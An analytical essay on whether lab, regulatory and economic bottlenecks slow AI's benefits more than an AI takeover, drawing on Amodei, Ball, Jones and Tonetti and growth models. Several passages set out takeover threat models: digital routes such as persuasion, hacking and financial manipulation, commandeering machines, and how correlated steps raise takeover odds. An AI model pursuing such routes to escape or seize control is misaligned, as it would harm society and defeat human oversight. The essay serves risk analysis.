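# Do physical-world bottlenecks limit the benefits of AI more than they limit AI takeover?

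## The claim that physical limits slow AI's benefits more than its dangers

Scientific and economic progress depends on many steps that have little to do with thinking. Cells take days to grow, a drug trial follows patients for years, and a factory needs permits, concrete and machinery before it makes anything. A bottleneck, which economists also call a weak link, is a necessary step or input that stays slow or scarce when other steps speed up. Many people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to surpass human experts still expect bottlenecks to limit its benefits for health and living standards.

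Some people who expect laboratory work and regulation to slow the benefits of a highly capable AI also warn that such an AI, or a small group using one, might seize control of society. If those limits can delay a cancer drug for years even when a brilliant AI does the research, it is unclear why a takeover, which looks harder, would go any faster. One answer is that a takeover could happen through computers and conversation, without needing a laboratory. Others doubt that those means would be enough.

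### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of AI, starting with the benefits. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and can work alone on a task for hours or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

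He rejects two guesses about what such a country could do. One is that it would transform the world within days; the other is that it would add very little, because data and social habits set the pace. To get between them he borrows from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and in the same way a project may gain little from more intelligence if something else is in short supply. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much faster or better a task gets done when more intelligence goes into it and everything else stays the same. Amodei lists five things that can keep those returns low:

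- The speed of the outside world. Experiments on animals can take months, and many experiments have to follow one another, each building on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even an extremely capable AI could predict the motion of three bodies under gravity only a little further ahead than present computers can.
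- Constraints from humans. The law requires clinical trials, and a technology that works, such as nuclear power, can lose much of its effect to regulation or misplaced fear.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light.

Biology faces most of these limits at once, yet Amodei predicts that it will make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few gifted people make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He therefore thinks that more and better minds could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He is very sceptical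 that biology could make a century's progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

Amodei also thinks clinical trials can be shortened. Much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work, which requires many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He also expects the limits to loosen over time as intelligence is used to find ways around them, such as replacing animal experiments with cell models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still estimates that curing most major diseases will take 5 to 10 years, now counted from the time of writing.

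All this is one informed person's guess, as he says himself. It is useful here mainly because it lists the limits separately, so readers can consider whether each one would also slow an attempt to take power.

### A limit that an AI can choose to ignore

The fourth of Amodei's five limits holds only if the AI is willing to obey it. He writes that many things are impossible without breaking laws or harming people, and that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals fit those of the people it serves, would not want to do them. With an unaligned AI, he adds in a parenthesis, "we're back to talking about risks". The other four limits would still apply to an unaligned AI, which could ignore the rules for clinical trials but would still have to wait for a tumour to shrink or grow.

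Even the fourth limit only partly disappears. Amodei also includes in it legal requirements, people's willingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. An AI can break rules, but it cannot simply decide that a population will cooperate or that a government will not intervene, and those human constraints matter most in a struggle for power.

### What a takeover would involve

Here, a takeover means that an AI system, or a small group using one, gains control over society that others can no longer reverse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes the danger of misaligned AI overpowering humanity from the danger of human takeover by whoever controls the AI.

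An AI could attempt a takeover by two broad routes, one digital and one physical. The digital route mainly uses computers and communication, through persuasion, cyberattacks or financial manipulation. The physical route needs new technology or equipment, such as a new pathogen, nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) or a large force of robots. These require the same laboratories and factories as a new medicine, so whatever delays the medicine should delay them too, except where breaking rules saves time. The claim that physical limits slow AI's benefits more than its dangers therefore depends largely on the digital route.

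A digital takeover would involve waiting too. When Amodei describes the speed of the outside world, he includes existing software and "anything involving communicating with people", and an AI that relied on hacking and persuasion would have to work with both. In a footnote he also likens an economy to a chaotic system, which suggests that it would be hard to steer one through its markets. But a person answers a message within minutes or days, whereas a study of long-term effects in patients can run for decades. If physical limits do slow a digital takeover less than they slow medicine, that is probably due more to these shorter waits than to the AI's freedom to break rules.

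Lasting control also requires more than breaking into computer systems. It is power that an AI can keep against resistance, including the power to keep electricity, chips and factories running. An AI that had stolen every password in a country would still run on machines that people maintain and can switch off. It might persuade, pay or threaten those people, or replace them with robots, and only the last option would require manufacturing.

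In a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which covers AI's dangers, Amodei writes that a country of geniuses that chose to take over the world would have "a fairly good shot" at it, by force or by influence. He considers the AI's lack of a body the best objection to this claim and gives two replies. The AI could commandeer existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build robots. It might also not need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Building robots would meet the physical limits he described in 2024, so the argument that a takeover could be fast has to rest mostly on the second reply. He puts no date on a takeover, and he does not think misalignment is inevitable or even probable from first principles. The two essays are consistent, but they do not amount to a forecast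 that takeover would come sooner than cures.

They do contain another reason to expect dangers to move faster, because slow institutions hold back the defence. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising very large numbers of people quickly. Amodei sees better odds for defenders in computer security, but worse odds in politics. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares governments facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

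The economist Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't increase greatly until machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. He adds that the same weak links may speed up the risks, because breaking a single link can do great harm, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### Four positions

Physical limits might hold back the benefits only, a takeover only, both, or neither for long.

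Amodei and Jones come closest to the first of these. Neither writes that a takeover would escape physical limits altogether, and Jones's examples are of damage, which is easier to cause than to use to gain control. It is therefore more accurate to describe them as claiming that physical limits slow AI's benefits more than its dangers, rather than its benefits alone.

No one is known to defend the reverse view, that physical limits would hold back a takeover but not the benefits. There are some reasons to hold it. Patients want cures, and Amodei himself remarks that new medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them. People would resist a takeover, and whoever attempted it would have to overcome opponents who adapt. The view seems to have no defenders because hardly anyone thinks that medicine is free of bottlenecks.

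Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, holds that physical limits apply to AI's dangers as well as its benefits. He expects machines more intelligent than people, probably within a decade, but in *2023* (2026) he distinguishes intelligence from knowledge. He argues that if a dry planet were about to get rain, no computation could show exactly where its rivers would run in 50 years any sooner than the rain itself would. Cells and economies are often unpredictable in the same way, so someone has to run the experiment. Other knowledge is secret or spread across many people. No single employee of the chipmaker TSMC, for example, knows how to do everything the firm does. To take over the world, an AI would need capital and hidden information, and it would have to deal with unpredictable systems and get past many procedures with human oversight. Ball thinks this combination would defeat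 even a misaligned AI with no safeguards around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to follow the usual course of invention and diffusion (the spread of a technology into everyday use), take a similar view.

Ball takes misuse seriously. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, quotes him calling AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model". But his argument against takeover has a gap, because the river example shows only that exact prediction can be impossible, and an attacker seldom needs it. For example, a general who cannot foresee the course of a battle can still win it by reacting faster than the other side.

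A reply on the forum LessWrong, *What if superintelligence is just weak*, makes a similar point, arguing that an AI would only have to be better than its human opponents, not all-powerful. It describes a world in which AI already runs the military, the media, the biolabs and a billion robots, and says the AI would then need some combination of securing power, acting in the physical world and sidelining humans. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks takeover is impossible, but it supports much of Ball's point about timing. Building and adopting a billion robots would be slow, and the world would presumably have had many of AI's benefits by the time it was done.

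The last position is that physical limits would not delay either AI's benefits or its dangers for long. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. A page on the book's companion website, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, grants that thinking a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

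The page then argues that a good enough reasoner can avoid much of the waiting by getting more out of old data, running many rough tests in parallel, or building a device that works whichever theory is true. Its historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early on a fifteen-year plan and $300 million under a $3 billion budget. That is a modest time saving, although improved methods let the project map most of the genome in its final two years.

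In an online discussion of Amodei's first essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way around most of his bottlenecks. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra goes further and expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, quotes Cotra's forecast and splits it into two claims. Epoch AI finds the first, that AI could rapidly improve AI, quite plausible. The second is that enough capable AIs could then build such technologies in a couple of years, but almost nobody has tried to work out how hard they are to build.

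### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can study the benefits through a long record of completed cases, such as drugs that reached patients and machines that firms adopted. No AI takeover has occurred, so they can measure only parts of one.

Economic and formal models can show how strong a bottleneck must be to cancel out a given gain in intelligence. But their results depend on numbers that nobody has observed for powerful AI, and many of the models measure success as gross domestic product (GDP), which Epoch AI considers a poor stand-in for the things people care about. World output does not show whether AIs could develop a bioweapon, and Epoch AI cites an argument that real GDP growth could even fall under full automation.

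Historical records give real durations, which models lack. They show how long trials and adoption took when people did the thinking, but not how much of that time a better mind would have saved. Experiments in a wet lab, where people or robots handle cells and chemicals, come closer to measuring that because they can test how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it, which is called uplift. But each experiment covers only a few tasks and the AI models available at the time. Experts' estimates look further ahead but rest on judgement.

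Persuasion experiments, cyber tests and market simulations all bear on the digital route, but none of them measures lasting control. A persuasion experiment can count changed opinions or donations, which are quite different from getting an official to hand over authority. A cyber test shows whether an AI can break into a system, usually without a defender who can disconnect it. Real incidents do have defenders, but the public hears only about those that somebody detected and reported. Market simulations can show whether trading programs learn to move prices, but the experimenter writes the rules, and no regulator steps in unless the experimenter adds one.

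Scenario studies try to combine these considerations into a single account. Writers such as Daniel Kokotajlo, and critics such as Vitalik Buterin, can show which step a takeover story depends on, though adding detail does not make the story more probable. Epoch AI proposes a stricter exercise, which is to choose one technology, state what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimate how long they would need to build it. Calculation of this kind has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation to show that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there, though Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked a successful example. It knows of only one public attempt that includes explicit assumptions about AI. In that study, Damon Binder designs a simple solar power system and finds that an economy assumed to have abundant robot labour could double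 it in weeks.

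## Economic models of how far intelligence can speed up research

Binder's study covers one technology, but the model in the economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) fits any field of research. Jones uses it to quantify what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He is not the Charles Jones who wrote about weak links, though the two reason in much the same way.

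### Research as a set of tasks

The model divides research into tasks such as designing a molecule, growing cells and analysing the results. People or machines can do each task, and machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory spreads a fixed budget over the tasks to make as much progress as possible. It uses a machine for a task only when that costs less than paying a person to do the same work. Progress can mean longer lives, higher productivity or stronger national security, so the model covers more than benefits.

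How much AI speeds up research then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how cost-effectively it does them, and the complementarity parameter θ (theta). The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks limit the overall pace of research.

θ determines which kind of average combines performance on separate tasks into an overall result. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. School exams work this way, since a student who gets 98% of the answers right scores 98%. A rocket with 98% of its parts working may not fly at all, so modeling it requires a lower θ.

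At θ = −1 the average is harmonic, which means it is 1 divided by the ordinary average of the numbers' reciprocals. If a team has a productivity of 1 at every task and then becomes infinitely productive at half of them, the reciprocals are 1 for the unchanged tasks and 0 for the rest. Their average is one half, so the team's overall productivity only doubles, from 1 to 2, as Benjamin Jones (2026) explains in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

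Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a third of a program's running time goes on a step that nobody can speed up, the program can never run more than three times as fast. The three-hour shopping trip has the same limit, because the hour in the shops would remain even if the drive took no time.

### The ceiling on progress

What would happen if machines became infinitely good at the research tasks they already do? In Benjamin Jones's model, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of

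(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

and s is the machines' share of research spending. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on staff, so he takes s to be one third. With θ = −1, b is one half and the exponent is −2. Two-thirds to the power −2 is 2.25, so infinitely capable machines would a little more than double the rate of progress.

The exponent of 2 reflects two gains of equal size. Perfect machines no longer drag down the harmonic average, which alone makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Their work also becomes free, so the laboratory can move their third of the budget to the remaining tasks, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast again. Most of the benefit comes from the first improvements to the machines. Machines ten times better would already make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times better would make it 2.0 times as fast.

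Even a ceiling of 2.25 is too high, because much of the machine spending goes to buildings, materials and instruments that a smarter computer would not improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the ceiling drops to 1.44.

The ceiling is much higher when AI also takes over work that people do now. At θ = −1, the ceiling is 1 divided by the square of the share of present spending that goes to tasks the improvement does not reach. If perfect machines do all their present tasks and a quarter of the human ones, half of present spending remains on tasks they do not reach, and the ceiling is 4. If they take over 90% of the human tasks, one fifteenth remains and the ceiling is 225.

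The figure of 225 assumes that every machine in the laboratory, including the centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. If productivity stays the same for half of the machine tasks, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 18. The table shows these cases for three values of θ.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Spending left on other tasks | Ceiling at θ = −0.5 | Ceiling at θ = −1 | Ceiling at θ = −2 |
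|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 83% | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 |
| All machine tasks | 67% | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 79 | 18 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |

The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did for economic growth. At θ = −1, AI can't achieve this, however intelligent it is, until it has taken over about half of the human research tasks. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the required share rises to about 78%. Amodei's prediction that AI could raise the rate of biological discovery at least tenfold thus rests on an assumption about how much of biologists'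 work AI can do.

Tenfold is a high threshold, and a much smaller increase would still change people's lives. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

These ceilings could be too high for medicine for three reasons. First, the model measures progress per dollar, but spending more can speed up research only so much. A five-year trial still takes five years even if a company can afford to run ten trials at once. Second, the multiples describe the first jump in speed, and later gains may be smaller if the easiest discoveries come first. Third, health depends on many organs. A patient cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so a large gain in lifespan needs rapid progress against many diseases, which Benjamin Jones describes as a double bottleneck.

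### How well anyone knows θ

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They used variation in research teams' membership to see how members' individual strengths combined. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

This is good evidence that a weak colleague holds back a strong one. With AI, the concern is instead that slow experiments will hold back fast thinking. Two biologists can partly replace each other, but neither can replace a colony of mice, so the right θ for AI might be lower than −1. It might also be higher, because laboratories could reorganise their work around a machine that thinks quickly and cheaply, in ways they wouldn't for an ordinary new colleague. The study also covers a narrow range of ability, since human researchers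 differ far less from one another than from the infinitely capable machine in the formula. Benjamin Jones notes in his paper that the study varied people and not machines, and replies that the same principles apply. The method does apply to AI, but that doesn't show that θ will have the same value.

He also offers evidence about machines. His computer can fit a statistical model to a very large dataset in about a minute, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not seem to understand the economy vastly faster than they did before. He says in his talk that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in fifty years, while productivity across the whole economy has roughly tripled. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye almost without limit, but astronomers are still puzzled by dark matter.

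These examples make it hard to believe that θ is well above zero. They don't establish its exact value, partly because, as he admits, nobody has a good measure of progress in a field like economics. The machines in these examples also did only one job each. An AI that could take over most of a researcher's tasks would change the share of work that machines do, the factor that matters most in his model.

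He suggests measuring θ directly by breaking a project into steps, varying how well each step is done, and seeing how much the final result changes. One test, PaperBench, already splits the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps that can be graded separately. The best AI system in the 2025 study completed 21% of them. But that work happens entirely on computers, so the test would give little idea of θ for a wet lab.

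### Mathematics and medicine

The model gives very different results for pure mathematics and drug development, even if θ is the same in both. A mathematician's work consists almost entirely of thinking, reading and writing. If AI became perfect at tasks that make up 99% of the cost of research, the formula at θ = −1 would give a ceiling of 10,000. Benjamin Jones concluded in 2025 that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in such a field, and AI systems have since settled several famous open problems in mathematics.

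To design a cancer drug, researchers have to find the mutation that drives the tumour and work out the structure of the protein it affects. They also have to study the chemical changes that cells make to the protein after producing it, using instruments such as mass spectrometers, because these changes affect how it behaves. Then they have to find a compound that blocks the protein without doing too much harm, and test it in cells, animals and people. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made predicting protein structures far faster. Benjamin Jones expects it to help, but not to make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times as fast, because so many of the other steps are experiments.

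Under the model, the fields most likely to speed up a lot are those where all of the work already happens on a computer, and he names software and algorithm design as examples. AI research is largely work of this kind, so AI might improve much faster than medicine does.

### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to everything a country produces. They describe bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to a θ of −1. They prefer a σ of 0.3, which corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, meaning stronger bottlenecks than in Benjamin Jones's examples.

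Their case for a low σ rests partly on data about computers. The share of national income paid for the use of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. In an economy with strong bottlenecks, the price of something that becomes abundant falls faster than its quantity grows, so its share of income shrinks. This evidence is more relevant to AI than evidence from differences between human colleagues, because it comes from machines.

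Their best-known example is free, unlimited software. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Charles Jones concludes in his slides that an infinite amount of it would make the country only 2% richer if σ is 0.5. With the pair's preferred value of 0.3, the gain is below 1%.

If machines instead became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, assumed to be one third of the economy, the same calculation gives a GDP increase of 19% with σ at 0.3 and 50% with σ at 0.5. Both figures hold the output of every other task fixed. In reality, some of the people whose work machines took over would move to the tasks that were still scarce, so the gain would be larger. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, adds that the health gains from AI research could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

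The calculations for software and cognitive work are snapshots. To look at growth over time, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. They run it with two sets of assumptions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant rate of growth.
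- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the equations no longer describe a real economy, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), even the fast version takes decades, because output depends on the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't yet do. But the results are sensitive to the inputs. Growth eventually runs away if the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation is above 1. Slides for the paper from January 2026 put this number at 1.40, with σ at 0.5, while the March version put it at 0.95 for the historical pattern, with σ at 0.3. The economists estimated how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry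 and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

In *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a February talk, Pablo Balsinde puts the delay before explosive growth at 75 years and adds that humanity may have time to deal with inequality and the existential risks of AI. The delay would allow time to deal with those risks only if the weak links that hold back growth also held back the risks, which the growth model does not address.

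### Objections to the models

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI, and that a growth economist could have written it ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would invest in whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. And it keeps the process of discovery fixed, although AI may help scientists choose better experiments and combine old results.

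Coey's other two suggestions concern labour. One is to add digital workers, whose supply grows with investment rather than population. The other is to let people and machines share a task, so that better machines make people faster at the bottleneck work.

All of these changes would probably raise the growth forecasts, but by unknown amounts, since Coey has not built the revised model and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". The changes would also help some tasks more than others. A million digital workers could read every paper on a disease and plan every experiment. They would take over a large share of the human tasks in Benjamin Jones's model, but the laboratory equipment and the waiting would stay the same. The incentive to reduce bottlenecks is more promising for medicine, because a drug company would pay a great deal for a reliable way to shorten a trial.

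A post on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of the simulations. Its author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. On this view, the elasticity would then no longer matter, because human labour would no longer be the bottleneck. The post also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have affected them much.

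This is mostly a disagreement about what to put into the model. If robots could do nearly everything by 2030, Jones and Tonetti's equations would also produce very fast growth. The main evidence for such robots is that AI has been completing longer and longer tasks on computers. The author asserts that this trend extends to physical work but doesn't show it. The claim that elasticity would stop mattering is also too strong. The author expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and elasticity would still determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else. Robots could also run a laboratory day and night without making cells divide any faster.

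### Whether bottlenecks soften with time

Amodei expects the limits to loosen as AI finds ways around them. Benjamin Jones's ceilings cannot be used to test this, because they describe an immediate jump with a fixed list of tasks. If researchers find a substitute for a slow step, the share of spending on slow work shrinks and the ceiling rises.

This kind of softening is built into Jones and Tonetti's model. When the set of automated tasks is fixed, σ alone determines how well machines can make up for scarce labour, but when firms can automate more tasks, the economy as a whole becomes more flexible than σ implies. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines for tasks already automated, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. With a σ of 0.1, the estimate falls to 57%. Most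 past growth therefore seems to have come from removing bottlenecks, much as Amodei says.

The speed of automation is still disputed. According to the same estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in American business as a whole, and about 4% in the computer industry. At those rates, automating half of the remaining tasks would take about 40 years across business and 17 in the computer industry. At θ = −1, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of human research tasks at a minimum. Doing that in ten years would require a rate of about 7% a year, and doing it in five would require 13%. The comparison is rough, since the historical rates cover whole industries and come from ChatGPT's estimates. AI may well take over thinking tasks that fast now, as it seems to have done with programming, but the record gives less reason to expect this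 of laboratory work.

New bottlenecks also tend to appear as old ones are removed. New tools can create new work for people, and the task that has improved least limits overall progress. If 5% of the tasks in the economy could never be automated, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6 times, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%.

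Some ways of avoiding a bottleneck require doing more of the slow work first. For example, before researchers can replace animal experiments with a cell model, they have to show that the model predicts what happens in animals and patients, which takes at least one more round of the slow experiments.

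## Models that ask whether the same limits apply to a takeover

The models of research and growth don't include an attacker, so they show how slowly an economy improves while some of its tasks stay slow, but not how quickly someone could damage it. Charles Jones has extended the idea of weak links to that question. He concludes that the economy's dependence on every link, which delays AI's benefits, could also make AI's harms arrive sooner.

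### One broken link

In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones describes a chain of 20 links. If 17 of them become infinitely strong, the other three still limit how much the chain can hold. But breaking just one link is enough to ruin the chain.

His examples of production work the same way. To sell a new iPhone, Apple has to design it, get the chips made, assemble and ship it, run shops and handle repairs, and trouble at any stage can destroy much of the value. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a $25 rubber seal failed. According to Conversable Economist, the accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, which is named after the seals and is an early version of the weak-link idea.

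Jones then suggests that someone using a very capable AI might hack the electricity grid, or hack the financial system and set everyone's bank balance to zero. They might also ask the AI to design a highly contagious virus, deadlier than Ebola, that causes no symptoms for a month. He grants that making the virus might require a wet lab. He sees the computer attacks as closer to being possible, because he thinks Anthropic's model Mythos can already hack about as well as the best human hackers.

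He came to this view recently. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) applied bottlenecks to growth and treated catastrophic risk as a separate subject. In the podcast, he recalls that the slow growth in his simulations reassured him at first, because if weak links kept a dangerous virus 20 or 30 years away, people would have time to prepare. By May 2026, he was warning in his slides that "harms can come quickly", and in June he said he was probably more worried than a year earlier.

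Jones does not calculate the size of the asymmetry, but the averaging formula used in the models of research can give a rough idea. Take 20 equally important tasks and a θ of −1. Becoming infinitely good at one task raises output by 5%. Cutting performance at one task to a tenth lowers output by 31%, and cutting it to zero leaves no output at all. With the stronger bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain shrinks to 2% and the loss from a cut to a tenth grows to 65%. The formula therefore supports his main point. It gives less support to his claim that perfecting 17 of the 20 tasks has only modest effects, since output would rise to 6.7 times its original level at a θ of −1 and to 2.3 times with the stronger bottlenecks.

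The formula also leaves out repair. Engineers can restart a power station, and a bank can restore its records from a copy. Jones points out that American incomes returned to their long-run trend within a decade of the Great Depression. According to an anonymous account of one of his talks, survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), he called attacks on the grid and the banks a huge problem but not an existential one.

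His argument about losing control to AI does not rely on weak links. He asks how people would feel if they learned that an alien spaceship was passing Pluto on its way to Earth, and recalls that meetings between advanced and less advanced societies have often ended badly for the less advanced ones. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Weak links give a reason to expect serious damage before the largest benefits, which is a different claim from expecting a takeover before those benefits.

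### Any one success or every step

A simple calculation shows how much those two claims differ. Suppose a country has four independent defences, and an attacker can do serious harm if any one of them fails. If each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the chance that at least one fails is 18.5%. If each has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 76%.

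Suppose a takeover needs four steps in a row. The AI might have to break into important networks, gain money and allies, get officials to obey it, and keep the power stations running when people resist. If each step has a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8%. An attacker with the same 30% chance at each point is therefore very unlikely to take over, even though it is very likely to cause harm.

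None of these figures is a forecast. Dividing a takeover into eight steps instead of four, and leaving each at 30%, gives a far smaller number without any new evidence. Defeating a single defence may also take several steps, so the 5% or 30% for each defence has to include everything an attacker must do to get past it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and the loss of control, through a series of steps from the first hazard to the final harm.

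Repeated attempts also change the result. Jones compares a widely available AI that can design weapons to a red button that anyone can press. The world has so far survived nuclear weapons partly because few parties have had such a button. If 8 billion people had one, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it, somebody almost certainly would. Jones answers the objection that most AI-designed viruses would fail by saying that the attacker could ask for a hundred of them. If each had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 63%.

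Medicine also benefits from repeated attempts, because companies can test many compounds and patients need only one that works. If a cure takes four steps that each have a 30% chance of success, a single candidate succeeds 0.8% of the time, but a hundred independent candidates give a 56% chance of at least one cure. The same calculation would apply to a hundred takeover attempts if they were independent, but they are unlikely to be. Researchers can try another drug after one fails, and they often learn something from the failure, whereas a failed takeover alerts the people who could stop the next one, and they may switch off the AI that tried it.

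Correlation also matters within a single attempt. Four defences that run the same software may share a flaw, and four steps towards a takeover may all depend on how capable one AI is. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be strong, with a 50% chance of success at each point, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each point is still 30%, but the results change, as the middle row of the table shows.

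| How the four points are related | At least one defence fails | All four takeover steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 30% each | 76% | 0.8% |
| Attacker equally likely to be strong (50% each) or weak (10% each) | 64% | 3.1% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% |

Correlation makes at least some damage less likely and a complete takeover more likely. If the correlation is perfect, the two are equally likely, and with a 5% chance at each point, the risk of damage falls from 18.5% to 5%. The argument that a takeover is improbable because it needs many steps therefore depends on the steps being fairly independent, and a single AI that is much better than people at everything would make them less independent.

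Defenders can lower the odds of a takeover by reacting to each step. If each success alerts people and halves the chance of the next, the chances are 30%, 15%, 7.5% and 3.75%, and a takeover that needs all four steps succeeds about once in 8,000 tries. Reacting doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one success, because the damage is done before anyone reacts.

### Permission, reach and destruction

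Besides needing only one success, an attacker might move faster than a medical researcher because it does not ask permission, it may have only one target, and destroying things is easier than building them. Each of these helps someone who wants to cause harm, but much of the advantage disappears when the aim is to take control.

An attacker can ignore the ethics boards and regulators that a drug company has to satisfy. This saves the most time when getting approval takes longer than the work itself. It saves less for a new virus, which someone would still have to make and test. Many digital permissions are harder to skip than a trial protocol. If a bank requires two employees to approve a large transfer, an attacker has to deceive both of them or find a way around the system that checks for their approvals.

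Working without permission usually means working in secret, which is slower. A drug company can advertise for patients, order equipment in its own name, publish a puzzling result and ask for advice. A covert group has to do without that help or get it by deception. It may also have to wait between actions so that nobody sees a pattern. An AI could open false accounts and write plausible messages much faster than a person, so secrecy would probably slow its digital work less than its purchases of laboratory equipment.

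Reach favours the attacker most clearly with disease, because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself. According to BlueDot's *Overview of AI risk exacerbation*, within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing omicron, a variant of COVID-19, about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans had caught it.

Some benefits, such as an AI tutor or a better program for reading scans, could spread almost as easily as a computer virus, though schools and hospitals would still have to decide to use them. In his San Francisco talk, Jones explains that any number of people can use an idea at once, and that OpenAI can serve a new algorithm to an enormous number of users soon after inventing it. The difference in reach is therefore partly between software and physical goods.

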